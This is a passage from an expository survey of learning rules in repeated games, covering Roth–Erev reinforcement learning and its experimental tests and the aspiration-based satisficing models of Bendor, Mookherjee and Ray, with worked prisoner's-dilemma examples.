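Suppose a player starts with propensities of 5 for cooperation and 5 for defection, cooperates, and earns 3. The probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to 8/13, or about 0.62. If the player had started with propensities of 50 and 50, the same payoff would have raised the probability only to 53/103, or about 0.51. The ratio of the initial propensities therefore determines the starting probabilities, and a larger sum slows learning.

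The sum also grows with experience, so learning is fast at first and then slow. Psychologists call this pattern the power law of practice. Roth and Erev trace it back at least to 1936. In a typical version, the time *T* that a task takes after *P* attempts is

*T* = *aP*^(−*b*)

With *b* = 0.5, the time halves between the first attempt and the fourth, but doesn't halve again until the sixteenth.

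Roth and Erev wanted a rule that used only what the players in their experiments could observe. A player whose offer is rejected does not find out which other offers would have been accepted, so the rule can't use that information. Roth and Erev also left out beliefs, because the experiments did not record them. The biologist C. B. Harley had proposed the same rule in 1981 as an approximation of evolution.

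### Forgetting and experimentation

The 1995 article already included two additions that Roth and Erev kept using in later work. One is experimentation: a fraction ε of each payoff goes to actions similar to the one that earned it. Psychologists had found something like this in pigeons, which respond more to similar signals after a reward for responding to one of them. The other is forgetting, which shrinks all propensities by a fraction φ in every round. With only two actions, a later version of the rule changes the propensities as follows:

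- the chosen action's propensity becomes (1 − φ)*q* + (1 − ε)*x*
- the other action's propensity becomes (1 − φ)*q* + ε*x*

With φ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the player who starts at 5 and 5 and earns 3 from cooperation ends the round with 6.9 and 5.1. The probability of cooperating is then 0.575 instead of 0.62.

Forgetting limits how slow learning can become. If a player earns 3 per round and forgets 0.1 percent of the total each round, the total stops growing at 3,000, because the player then forgets as much as they earn. Experimentation keeps actions that are similar to a successful one from dying out.

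In 1995 Roth and Erev set φ to 0.001, ε to 0.05 or 0.1, and the sum of the initial propensities to 10, without fitting these values to data. When Erev and colleagues fitted a related rule to nine guessing tasks in 1999, they estimated ε = 0.18 and φ = 0.075. Forgetting is much faster with this φ, and a payoff loses half its weight in about nine rounds.

### Three games, ten rounds

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 1,000 tokens and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive amount, so the proposer should demand almost everything. This is the game's perfect equilibrium, meaning one that doesn't depend on threats a player would not want to carry out. Many other divisions are Nash equilibria, because a proposer has no reason to demand more from someone who would refuse.

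In the market game, several buyers, usually nine, bid for an object worth 1,000 tokens to each. The seller can accept or reject the highest bid. In the perfect equilibrium, competition drives the price to 995 or 1,000, so the seller gets all or nearly all of the object's value.

In the best-shot game, two players decide in turn how many units of a shared good to provide, and only the larger amount counts. Each unit costs its provider 82 cents. If the first player provides nothing, the second does best by providing four units. The first player then earns $3.70 and the second 42 cents.

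Roth and three colleagues had run the ultimatum and market games in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. Vesna Prasnikar and Roth had run the best-shot game in a separate study. In all three games, participants played ten rounds in the same role and faced a different opponent each round.

In the market game, opening bids varied widely, but by the tenth round almost 40 to over 70 percent of bids, depending on the country, were at the highest feasible prices. First movers in the best-shot game also learned to provide nothing. But in the ultimatum game, proposers stayed far from demanding everything. The most common opening demand was 500 tokens in every country, and by the tenth round it had risen in Israel and Japan but not in Slovenia or the United States.

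Roth and Erev modeled these experiments using simplified games with fewer actions. They estimated the initial propensities from the first two rounds of real play, then simulated play with the learning rule. The table shows the ultimatum game. Demands from the first two rounds are rounded to the nearest hundred tokens.

| Country | Demanded 500 at first | Demanded 600 at first | Most common demand in round 10 | Simulations in which the most common demand exceeded 500 after ten rounds |
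|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 37% | 28% | 600 | 49% |
| Japan | 34% | 22% | 550 and 600 | 16% |
| United States | 50% | 28% | 500 | 10% |
| Slovenia | 60% | 20% | 500 | 1% |

The starting point strongly affected the Slovenian simulations. In the first two rounds, demands near 600 earned an average of about 500 tokens, while demands near 500 earned about 400. But the simulated proposers began with a propensity for 500 three times as high as for 600, so they collected rewards from 500 about three times as often. In most simulations, 500 was still the most common demand after 1,000 rounds.

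The same rule moves quickly towards equilibrium in the market game because only the highest bid earns anything. In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a demand for 900 tokens gets only 100 more than one who rejects it, so responders learn only very slowly to accept such demands. A proposer gets nothing if a demand for 900 is rejected, but gets 600 if a demand for 600 is accepted. Proposers therefore give up extreme demands long before responders learn to accept them, which leaves responders few chances to learn.

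The simulations predicted the direction of learning more reliably than its speed. After ten rounds, only 8 to 38 percent of simulated bids in the market game were at the highest price, well below the share among real buyers. Simulated buyers took about 100 rounds to reach around 70 percent. Roth and Erev also helped them by departing from the basic rule. Since everyone in the experiment learned the winning price, they reinforced the winning bid for all buyers, including those who had bid something else.

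In one version of the best-shot experiment, players knew that both had the same payoff table. In the other, they knew only their own payoffs. Both real and simulated players approached equilibrium faster with full information, even though the learning rule doesn't use the other player's payoffs. In the simulations, the difference came entirely from the initial propensities. With full information, first movers provided nothing 59 percent of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 33 percent without it. Roth and Erev infer that knowing the other player's payoffs may mainly affect how people start, and that they then learn in much the same way. But the test is fairly lenient, because there are only ten rounds to predict and the real opening choices already contain much of the answer.

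### Why the medium term matters

Roth and Erev also ran the ultimatum simulations for much longer, starting from random propensities. In one version of the rule, an action disappeared for good once its probability fell below 1 percent. After 100,000 rounds, the most common demand was 900, the highest in the simplified game, in only 5 of 100 simulations. In another version, with forgetting and experimentation, the most common demand was 800 in 80 of 100 simulations. The five simulations they continued to a million rounds all ended at 900.

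The two models look completely different in the limit, but their average demands were similar for about the first 10,000 rounds, and both stayed far from equilibrium over any period an experimenter could observe. Roth and Erev compare this to coastlines. Even if the sea eventually turns every coast into a sandy beach, the difference between granite and sandstone helps explain why some coasts still have cliffs.

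Roth and Erev give two reasons for paying more attention to the path of learning than to its limit. First, real situations seldom stay the same for long. None of the annual labour markets Roth had studied went 50 years without changing enough to become a different game. Second, once learning has become very slow, small influences that the model leaves out can outweigh it. The argument seems sound, but predicting the path requires knowing where people start and how fast they learn, which equilibrium analysis does not.

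### Predicting other people's experiments

Because ten rounds show little about how fast people learn, Erev and Roth (1998) turned to longer experiments in *Predicting How People Play Games*. They gathered every experiment they could find in which people played a game with a unique mixed equilibrium for at least 100 rounds, and added one of their own, for a total of twelve games. They simulated each experiment with parameters estimated from the others, so that the rule was not fitted to the same choices it had to predict.

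Even the basic rule, with a single parameter for the strength of the initial propensities, consistently predicted choices better than equilibrium did. Adding forgetting and experimentation improved the predictions further, and so did using a noisy version of fictitious play. The mean squared errors of the fitted learning models ranged from 0.0059 to 0.010, or typical errors of about 8 to 10 percentage points in predicting how often people chose an action.

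Erev and Roth deliberately left out experiments in which players could reward each other for cooperating, a subject they took up in 2001. So the rule's success in these twelve games is not evidence about how fixed partners play a prisoner's dilemma.

### What happens if every payoff rises by 100

A technical weakness of the basic rule is that adding the same amount to every payoff changes its predictions. Suppose a person guesses which of two lights will come on, earning 4 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If both propensities start at 5, a correct first guess raises the probability of repeating it to 9/14, or 0.64, while a wrong guess leaves it at 0.5. If 100 is added to both payoffs, a correct guess raises the probability to 109/114, or 0.96, and a wrong one raises it to 105/110, or 0.95. The player will then probably keep guessing the same light, almost regardless of whether the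 first guess was right.

Adding a constant does affect people, but differently. In the earlier guessing experiments, people learned more slowly with payoffs of 4 and 0 than with 2 and −2, but about as fast with 6 and 2 as with −2 and −6. To check whether the first effect also occurs in a game, Erev and colleagues had 28 pairs of students play a constant-sum game for 500 rounds without seeing the payoff table. Half the pairs got 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the other half got 0.5 and −0.5. Students who could lose points chose the action that had earned more so far 68 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. The difference was small but statistically significant.

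In 1996 Erev and Roth had already proposed a rule that could produce this effect. Players measure each payoff *x* against an adjustable reference point ρ and add *x* − ρ to their propensities, subject to forgetting and experimentation. Payoffs below the reference point therefore make an action less likely. The reference point starts at 0 and follows experience:

- if *x* is at or below ρ, the reference point moves 2 percent of the way towards *x*
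- if *x* is above ρ, it moves 1 percent of the way

With payoffs of 2 and −2, the rule treats wrong guesses as failures from the start. With 4 and 0, wrong guesses initially have no effect, so learning is slower. But the rule also predicts a large difference between payoffs of 6 and 2 and those of −2 and −6, which people did not show. With payoffs of 104 and 100, it predicts nearly random guessing even after 500 rounds, whether or not the same light comes on every time, because the reference point takes over 100 rounds to catch up.

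Perhaps the reference point starts at 0 only when 0 is a possible payoff. To test this, Erev and colleagues added 50 rounds in which everyone received 0 whatever they guessed. This should have restored the difference between the 6-and-2 and −2-and-−6 groups, but it did not. They got the same result with people who knew only that they had to choose between two keys. With nine people per group, these experiments could have missed a small difference, but the rule predicted a large one.

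Erev and colleagues then tried two ways to fix the model. One lets players forget faster and adjust their reference point faster when recent rewards or losses are large relative to their variability. The other replaces totals with average payoffs and uses logit choice, which depends only on payoff differences, so adding 100 to every payoff does not affect players' choices. This could not explain why people learned faster with payoffs of 2 and −2 than with 4 and 0, so players in this model also sometimes choose whichever action has led to fewer losses.

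The model with averages fitted the guessing tasks better, but the improved reference-point model was better at predicting the twelve games from 1998. Erev and colleagues applied both models to those games without refitting them, and the mean squared error was 0.0071 for the reference-point model and 0.0095 for the model with averages. Both errors were within the range that Erev and Roth had obtained by fitting models to games. A rule estimated from people guessing lights can therefore predict fairly well how other people play against each other, although the guessing data do not show which rule is best for games.

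### Forty random games

Researchers had not chosen the twelve games at random, and equilibrium predicted play much worse in some researchers' games than in others'. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, avoided this problem by drawing forty games at random. In each game, two players chose between A and B, and their choices determined the probability that one of them would win 4 cents. Otherwise, the other player won. The researchers drew the four probabilities independently and kept a game only if it had a unique mixed equilibrium.

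Each pair played one game 500 times and knew its probabilities. The researchers estimated the models' parameters from the first thirty games, each played by one pair. They then tested the models on the other ten games, each played by nine pairs, three each in Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh.

One of these ten games had the following probabilities that the first player would win:

| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
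|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses A** | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| **First player chooses B** | 0.82 | 0.92 |

In equilibrium, the first player chooses A 22 percent of the time and the second player 85 percent. The first players came close, choosing A 35 percent of the time in the first 100 rounds and 26 percent in the last 100. The second players increased their use of A only from 45 to 57 percent. They had little reason to choose it more often, because against someone who chose A 26 percent of the time, they would have won 16 percent of rounds with A and 18 percent with B.

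To judge whether a prediction is good enough to be useful, the researchers compared it with simply watching other people play. The equivalent number of observations is the number of pairs one would have to watch in a game before their average predicted a new pair as well as the model does. Let *S*² be the variance between pairs in the same game. If someone predicts a new pair's behaviour from the average of *m* others, the expected squared error is *S*² + *S*²/*m*. The first part arises because pairs differ, and the second because an average of *m* pairs is imprecise. Setting this equal to the model's mean squared error *M* gives

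equivalent number of observations = *S*² / (*M* − *S*²)

For the first 100 rounds, *S*² was 0.0320. The reinforcement rule had an error of 0.0329, so it predicted about as well as data from 37 pairs would. Equilibrium had an error of 0.0750, equivalent to data from 0.7 pairs, so watching a single pair would have given a better prediction.

| Prediction | All 500 rounds | First 100 rounds | Last 100 rounds |
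|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Noisy fictitious play | 8.9 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Noisy fictitious play, adjusted for payoff variability | 13.6 | 7.1 | 107.1 |

The measure also suggests how to combine a model with data. A researcher who has observed nine pairs and has a model that scores 13.6 on it should give the model about 60 percent of the weight, since 13.6 / (13.6 + 9) is about 0.6.

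The measure exaggerates the differences between learning models, because when a model's error is close to *S*², a tiny change in the error changes the measure a lot. If the reinforcement rule's error in the first 100 rounds had been 0.0334 instead of 0.0329, it would have been worth about 24 pairs instead of 37. The gap between the learning models and equilibrium is much larger and more reliable. EWA, which has more parameters, fitted the first thirty games best but predicted the other ten slightly less well than simpler models.

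This study also uses a different reinforcement rule from the 1995 one. Players keep a weighted average payoff for each action, move it a quarter of the way towards each new payoff, and choose between actions with a logit rule. Erev and colleagues report similar results for the reinforcement models from 1998, so the details of the rule seem to matter little in these games.

### If play never ended

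The long-run behaviour of the basic rule is harder to work out than that of Cross's rule because each player's steps shrink at their own rate. A player's total grows by whatever the player earns, so a player with an average payoff of *m* has a total of roughly *mn* after *n* rounds. Players who earn more therefore learn more slowly. Beggs (2005), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a version of the replicator equation due to the biologist John Maynard Smith governs the long run. It divides the usual change by the average payoff:

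d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*u* − *m*) / *m*

Adding a constant to all payoffs leaves *u* − *m* unchanged but raises *m*, so it slows learning here too. Time in this equation corresponds to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so players move about as far between rounds 100 and 1,000 as they do between rounds 10 and 100.

Because its steps shrink, the basic rule keeps players from getting stuck on inferior actions, as Cross learners can. Hopkins and Posch prove that if all payoffs and initial propensities are positive, players have no chance of settling on anything that isn't a Nash equilibrium. A player who uses running totals and has almost settled on an inferior action keeps returning to the better one. Each return earns more than usual, so the better action's probability eventually stops shrinking.

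What players learn can depend on how fast the steps shrink. The economist Brian Arthur used a variant in which the player rescales all propensities after round *n* to add up to *Cn*, where *C* is a constant. Hopkins and Posch consider a game in which one action always pays 2 and the other always pays 1. If *C* is below 1, players can end up taking the worse action forever. With *C* = 0.5, for example, the better action's probability can shrink like 1/*n*² instead of 1/*n*, and a player may then never try it again.

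Statisticians had found the same rule useful for clinical trials. They fill an urn with a different type of ball for each treatment, draw a ball to choose the next patient's treatment, and add another ball of that type if the treatment works. Hopkins and Posch note that this is the Roth–Erev rule with payoffs of 1 and 0, and that in the long run almost all patients get the best treatment. In the guessing task, the rule therefore predicts that people will slowly move beyond probability matching towards always guessing the more frequent light, as they did in longer experiments.

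The outcome of the rule in games depends on how the players' interests are related. Hopkins and Posch show that if both players always receive the same payoff, or would after a suitable rescaling, they almost always end up in a pure equilibrium. For example, two drivers who meet repeatedly will settle on the same side of the road. Ianni gives conditions under which players are certain to reach an equilibrium where each would lose by switching.

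Beggs proves that in constant-sum games, average payoffs converge to what each player would earn in equilibrium. If these games have two actions per player and a unique mixed equilibrium, choice probabilities also converge. The forty random games were of this type, yet many players were still far from equilibrium after 500 rounds. Hopkins and Posch could not extend the result to games that become constant-sum only after rescaling, because rescaling changes how fast each player learns.

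*Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) finds that reinforcement learning with experimentation and noisy fictitious play both follow slightly altered versions of the replicator equation. In many games the two models therefore lead to the same long-run outcome, although only players who use fictitious play form beliefs about each other.

Beggs also proves that players eventually stop using actions that are always worse than another action. They therefore end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but this can take a very long time. One example is the 4-3-1-0 game with 1 added to each payoff to make all payoffs positive, and with both players starting with propensities of 5 and 5. On the average trend, the probability of cooperating takes about 1,100 rounds to fall from 50 to 10 percent, and about 190,000 rounds to fall to 1 percent. A pair that happens to cooperate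 often at the start can take even longer.

More information can even prevent players from learning to defect. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games* (Funai, 2019) lets players also add to their propensities what unchosen actions would have earned. Under certain conditions, they end up choosing each action in proportion to its expected payoff. In the dilemma with 1 added to each payoff, the only such outcome has both players cooperating about 41 percent of the time. Defection always earns exactly 1 more than cooperation each round, but both propensities keep growing, and players' choices depend only on the ratio between them.

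## Aspirations that must fit experience: Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994 to 2001

Under the basic Roth–Erev rule, a player who earns 1 from mutual defection becomes a little more inclined to defect. Someone who had expected 3 might treat the same payoff as a failure and try cooperating instead. A model of such players needs an aspiration level, and its predictions can change completely with the level the modeller picks. Jonathan Bendor, Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray limited the modeller's choice by asking which aspirations two players could keep for long, given the payoffs those aspirations lead to.

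### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon doubted that people have the knowledge and computing skill that economic theory assumes. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he modeled people as dividing results into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of searching for the best option. For example, someone selling a house might regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. The seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. A seller in that position only needs a threshold. Simon later used the word "satisficing" for keeping an option that is good enough and searching for another only when the current one isn't. He expected the threshold to rise when people easily find satisfactory options and to fall when they don't.

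In 1957 the psychologist Sidney Siegel proposed a way to locate the threshold. When the possible results are ranked from worst to best, the aspiration level is the result that adds the most satisfaction over the one just below it. If a student values the grades D, C, B and A at 0, 2, 9 and 10, the largest increase is from C to B, so the student aspires to a B. Measuring aspirations this way avoids the circularity of inferring them from the choices they are supposed to explain. Becker and Siegel (1962) continued this work in *Utility and Level of Aspiration*.

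Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray did not measure aspirations. They derived them from the game.

### The 1994 model

Two players play the same game repeatedly, each with a fixed aspiration level. If an action earns more than the player aspires to, the player becomes more likely to repeat it. If it earns less, the player gives every other action some chance in the next round. The Bush–Mosteller rule meets these conditions, and most of the theorems hold for any rule that meets them and a few other conditions. Players also occasionally tremble, restarting from a random mixed strategy.

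Because of the trembles, the long run does not depend on how the players began. Whenever both restart in the same round, their earlier play stops affecting what they do. If each restarts with probability 0.01, this happens about once in 10,000 rounds. Each pair of aspiration levels therefore leads to a single long-run pattern of play.

Bendor and colleagues first analyze play without trembles, assuming that no payoff exactly equals an aspiration level. The players can settle on a pair of actions that satisfies them both, or one player can settle on an action that always satisfies that player and never the partner. If either outcome is possible in the game, play is certain to end in one of them.

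In the 4-3-1-0 dilemma, two players who both aspire to 2 must end up cooperating, because nothing else satisfies both. Suppose instead that Ann aspires to 0.5 and Bob to 2. When Ann defects, she earns 4 or 1 and is always satisfied, but Bob earns 0 or 1 and never is. Unless they settle on mutual cooperation, Ann ends up defecting forever while Bob keeps switching.

The proof relies on the fact that success makes players more likely to repeat an action. If two Bush–Mosteller players with step sizes of one half each cooperate with probability 0.5, they have about an 8 percent chance of cooperating in every round from then on. If they fail, disappointing payoffs soon return them to a state where they again have at least some minimum chance of cooperating forever. Since they can keep trying indefinitely, they eventually reach permanent cooperation.

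The theorem also applies to the minimal social situation, in which each player can only reward or punish the other. Pairs must eventually reach mutual reward, however gradually they learn, as long as a punished player gives some probability to pressing the other button. Mitropoulos's simulated Roth–Erev players, who learned nothing from a payoff of 0, did not meet this condition.

### Aspirations that confirm themselves

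If Ann always defects and Bob defects in half the rounds, Ann averages 2.5 and Bob 0.5. Ann would probably come to expect more than 0.5, and Bob less than 2. Bendor and colleagues therefore require each player's aspiration to equal that player's long-run average payoff, given both players' aspirations.

This requirement excludes very little by itself. Suppose Ann aspires to 4 and always defects, while Bob aspires to 0 and always cooperates. Both get what they aspire to, so neither has a reason to change. But if Bob defects by accident (a "tremble"), he gets 1, which is more than he aspires to, so he becomes inclined to defect again and the arrangement breaks down. Bendor and colleagues accept an outcome only if play stays close to it despite rare trembles.

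They define two versions of this idea. Suppose trembles are frequent enough that two cooperators average 2.97 instead of 3. In an equilibrium with consistent aspirations, both must aspire to exactly 2.97, and their aspirations must keep matching their average payoffs as trembles become rarer. In an equilibrium with nearly consistent aspirations, they can aspire to 3 from the start, because the gap between 3 and their average payoff closes as trembles vanish. Every consistent equilibrium is also nearly consistent. At least one consistent equilibrium exists if players' choice probabilities respond smoothly to their aspirations.

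### How cooperation recovers

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma meets even the stricter requirement. To see why a player doesn't learn that defection pays better, suppose Ann and Bob aspire to slightly less than 3, have step sizes of one half, and have been cooperating with certainty. Ann then trembles, and her probability of cooperating falls to 0.4. One possible sequence is:

| Result of the round | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff | Ann's new probability of cooperating | Bob's new probability of cooperating |
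|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann defects, Bob cooperates | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Ann is pleased with her 4 and Bob is unhappy with his 0, so both become more inclined to defect. Once both defect, they are disappointed and drift back towards cooperation. Two players who follow win-stay, lose-shift recover in the same way, but here the recovery depends partly on luck. After the first defection, the chance that both defect in the next round is only 40 percent. If Ann exploits Bob a second time, that chance rises to 68 percent, so she can't expect to keep earning 4 for long.

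Cooperation lasts because the gains from defecting are temporary. Over the first two rounds in the table, Ann earns 5, when she could have earned 6 by cooperating with Bob. Bob stops cooperating only because his payoff from it has fallen. He isn't trying to punish Ann and may not even know that she exists, although to an observer he would seem to be using something like a trigger strategy. Ann isn't deterred either, since the 4 she earned by defecting made defection more attractive to her.

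Ann would not do better by aspiring to more, either. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) compares players with different fixed aspirations who repeat an action that satisfies them and otherwise switch. Against a partner whose aspiration lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, a player does best with an aspiration in the same range. If Ann aspires to 3.5 and Bob to 2, they cycle through mutual cooperation, Ann exploiting Bob, and mutual defection. Ann then averages about 2.67, compared with the 3 she would get with an aspiration in that range.

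The recovery fails under random matching, because in a population of 1,000 Bob's next defection will almost certainly be against somebody other than Ann. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* mentions an experiment in which cooperation rose with experience under fixed matching but not under random matching. This fits the argument, although people who deliberately punish defectors could produce the same result.

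Larger groups have trouble cooperating too. If each member independently returns to cooperation with probability one half after a breakdown, two players return together one time in four, but ten players only one time in 1,024. In a larger group, a single defection also does less harm to each of the others, so they react less. Bendor and colleagues conclude that cooperation is impossible in a game with infinitely many players, each too small to affect the rest.

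The players cooperate even though they can find the better action. In a game against nature, where each action pays a fixed amount, consistent aspirations always lead a single player to the best action. Someone who has settled on an action that pays 2 will sooner or later try one that pays 3 by accident, be pleased, and stay with it. In the dilemma, Ann also finds the action that pays more, but Bob's reaction takes the gain away.

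### Why mutual defection can last too

If both players aspire to 1 and always defect, each gets exactly 1 and has no reason to change. If Ann cooperates by accident, she gets 0, is disappointed, and goes back to defecting. Bob gets 4, which is more than he aspired to, and keeps defecting, so the players return to mutual defection.

Two players who aspire to 1 would also be satisfied with mutual cooperation, but a single tremble can end it. If Ann defects by accident, she gets 4 and is satisfied, while Bob gets 0 and starts to defect. When both defect, they earn the 1 they aspire to, so they keep defecting. They leave mutual defection only if both tremble in the same round. If each trembles once in 1,000 rounds, that happens about once in a million rounds, so the pair spends nearly all its time defecting.

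Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium with nearly consistent aspirations, and with fully consistent ones under some further conditions. Aspirations between 1 and 3 are consistent with neither mutual defection nor mutual cooperation. For example, two players who both aspire to 2 end up cooperating and earn 3. The model thus allows two long-run outcomes for the same game, and players with low aspirations can keep earning low payoffs.

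### Protected equilibria

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1998), in *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games*, replace the repeated trembles with a simpler test. After the players settle into a pattern of play, a single small shock changes one player's choice probabilities. The pattern is stable if the players always return to it.

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, also let aspirations change, but only between long blocks of play. After each block, each player's aspiration moves towards their average payoff from that block. Suppose both players start with an aspiration of 2 and move halfway to that average each time. If they learn to cooperate in the first block and earn 3, their aspirations rise to 2.5, then 2.75, approaching 3. If they instead start at 0.5, settle into mutual defection and earn 1, their aspirations rise to 0.75, then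 0.88, approaching 1.

In a pure steady state, each player always takes the same action and aspires to exactly what it earns. The 2001 article shows that every such state is individually rational, and is also either Pareto-efficient or a protected Nash equilibrium. In the 4-3-1-0 game, these terms have the following meanings:

- **Individually rational:** each player gets at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves by choosing a single action. Defecting guarantees at least 1, so this excludes the outcome in which Bob cooperates for 0 while Ann defects.
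- **Pareto-efficient:** no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Mutual cooperation is efficient. Mutual defection is not, because both would prefer to cooperate.
- **Protected Nash equilibrium:** a player who deviates loses by it and doesn't hurt the other. If Ann deviates from mutual defection, her payoff falls from 1 to 0 and Bob's rises from 1 to 4.

The converse is nearly true. Any efficient pair of actions that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves is a pure steady state. So is any protected equilibrium in which a deviating player strictly loses. The players reach each of these states from a range of initial aspirations, so none of the states requires aspirations to start at exact values.

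Protection matters because a player whose payoff falls starts trying other actions. Suppose two firms sell the same product, produce it at no cost, and face a price of 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one accidentally expands to 5 units, it earns 15 and its rival earns 12. Both are dissatisfied and try other outputs, and they may find that they earn 18 each when both make 3 units. The equilibrium is therefore unprotected. In this type of market, the only pure outcomes that survive are fully collusive, even though the firms have made no agreement.

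When two candidates care only about winning an election, one's gain is always the other's loss, so every outcome is Pareto-efficient. The result therefore depends on individual rationality. Each candidate can guarantee an even chance of winning by adopting the median voter's preferred policy, and Bendor and colleagues find that this policy is the only stable outcome.

### What inertia does

An unprotected equilibrium can be hard to leave if both players react in the same way. Suppose two colleagues, Ann and Bob, each choose between an old and a new file format. They earn 3 each if both use the new one, 1 each if both use the old one, and 0 if their choices differ. At first, both use the old format and aspire to a payoff of 1. Ann then tries the new one, and both get 0. If each switches after a failure, Ann returns to the old format just as Bob adopts the new one. Their choices still differ,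 so both switch again.

With inertia, a player sometimes repeats an action even after it fails. If Ann sticks with the new format while Bob switches to it, both earn 3, so a single tremble can move the pair out of the old format. Another tremble can move them back if they still aspire to 1, but their average payoff over time is more than 1. An aspiration of 1 is therefore inconsistent with experience, and the only lasting outcome is that both use the new format.

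In the prisoner's dilemma, inertia slows the recovery because two players who aspire to nearly 3 and are both defecting need to return to cooperation in the same round. If each stays put half the time, both switch in only one round in four. Inertia helps when one player has to wait for the other to switch.

Bendor and colleagues also have a technical reason for including inertia. Their examples allow only a limited set of choice probabilities, such as multiples of one percent, so the smallest adjustment is a whole step. The adjustment would therefore jump from zero to a whole step as soon as a payoff exceeded the player's aspiration. To avoid this jump, they make inertia depend on the payoff. The player becomes more likely to change nothing as the payoff approaches the aspiration, and is certain to change nothing when the two are equal.

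In some coordination games, a bad equilibrium can survive accidental deviations. For example, two hunters earn 3 each if they hunt a stag together and 1 each if both hunt hares. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, while the other catches hares without competition and earns 1.5. If both hunt hares and aspire to 1, and one accidentally tries for the stag, the other earns more than 1 and keeps hunting hares. The first earns less than 1 and goes back to hares.

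This prediction differs from that of well-known models by Kandori, Mailath and Rob and by Young, published in 1993. In those models, players usually give a best response to recent play but occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become rare, the hunters end up almost always hunting the stag, because against a partner who is equally likely to do either, the stag earns 1.5 on average and hares earn 1.25. Satisficing hunters with low aspirations can keep hunting hares even though the stag is both more rewarding and, in this sense, less risky.

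### Fewer outcomes than the folk theorem

Under the folk theorem, two patient players in the 4-3-1-0 game can average any amount between 1 and 3 each. For instance, they could earn 2 each by taking turns exploiting one another, with each threatening to defect forever if the other breaks the pattern. The players in Bendor and colleagues' model cannot sustain this alternation. If both aspire to 2, only mutual cooperation satisfies both, so they end up earning 3 each. When both players earn the same average payoff in this model, it can only be 1 or 3.

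Some unequal outcomes also remain possible. The 1994 article shows that in any unequal equilibrium, one player must average more than 3 and the other between 1 and 3. This does not rule out, for example, the pair alternating between mutual cooperation and rounds in which Ann exploits Bob, which would give Ann an average of 3.5 and Bob 1.5.

The satisficing model predicts fewer outcomes than the folk theorem, but that alone does not make it better, because the two theories rest on different assumptions. The folk theorem describes the outcomes players could sustain if they understood the game and cared enough about the future, while Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray describe where players who understand almost nothing would settle. Their model still cannot be used to predict whether a particular pair will cooperate without information about the players' initial aspirations.

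### How much depends on the assumptions

The argument for cooperation works only if aspirations change more slowly than choices. When both players defect, both must still regard a payoff of 1 as a failure. If Bob had responded to being exploited by quickly lowering his aspiration below 1, he would have been satisfied with mutual defection and kept defecting. Bendor and colleagues accept the psychological evidence that aspirations adapt to experience, and they treat their equilibria as the resting points of a fuller theory. But they do not show that players whose aspirations change every round would reach those points.

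A more serious problem is that some of the results depend on coincidences that take very long to occur. Two shops that set prices weekly and each restart their learning once in 1,000 weeks would both restart in the same week about once in 19,000 years, so such results hardly apply to actual shops. The result on recovery from a single defection is more useful, because fast learners can recover within a few rounds. Slow learners may take far longer, as in Izquierdo and colleagues' simulations.

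The results also depend on how players weigh past payoffs. If Bob has earned 3 from cooperation in 100 rounds and then gets 0 once, a Bush–Mosteller rule with a step size of one half cuts his probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.5. If he judged cooperation by its average payoff, as Zschache's meliorating players did, he would hardly react, and Ann could keep exploiting him. Bendor and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to small groups whose members respond mainly to recent experience.

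Even among rules with aspirations, the details affect which outcomes last. In *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (2018), players become more likely to choose an action both because they repeat it and because it satisfies them. In coordination games, only the equilibria with the highest payoffs for everyone survive rare disturbances under this rule. Without the satisfaction effect, the less risky equilibrium can survive instead, even if its payoffs are lower. Bendor and colleagues' hunters, by contrast, can remain in an equilibrium that is both riskier and lower in payoff, provided they never expected anything better.

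## Aspirations that move with experience, 1997 to 2025

In Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray's models, two players who expect a payoff of only 1 can keep defecting almost forever, because their aspirations stay fixed while they learn. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues let aspirations change after every round in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998). They showed that two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma then cooperate most of the time in the long run, if aspirations change slowly and random disturbances are rare.

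### The 1998 rule

A player remembers only the last action and a current aspiration level. Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, applies the same rule to bargaining and sets it out as follows:

1. A player whose payoff is at least as high as the aspiration repeats the action.
2. A player whose payoff falls short switches with a probability that grows with the shortfall but never reaches one. Even a very disappointed player may therefore repeat the action, which is a form of inertia.
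3. The aspiration *A* then moves towards the payoff *u* and becomes λ*A* + (1 − λ)*u*. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how persistent aspirations are.
4. With a small probability, a tremble shifts the new aspiration up or down at random. Napel suggests the weather, a bad night's sleep or experience in some other game as causes.

With λ = 0.9, the aspiration moves a tenth of the way toward the latest payoff each round. It is therefore a running average in which older payoffs have less weight.

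### From defection to cooperation

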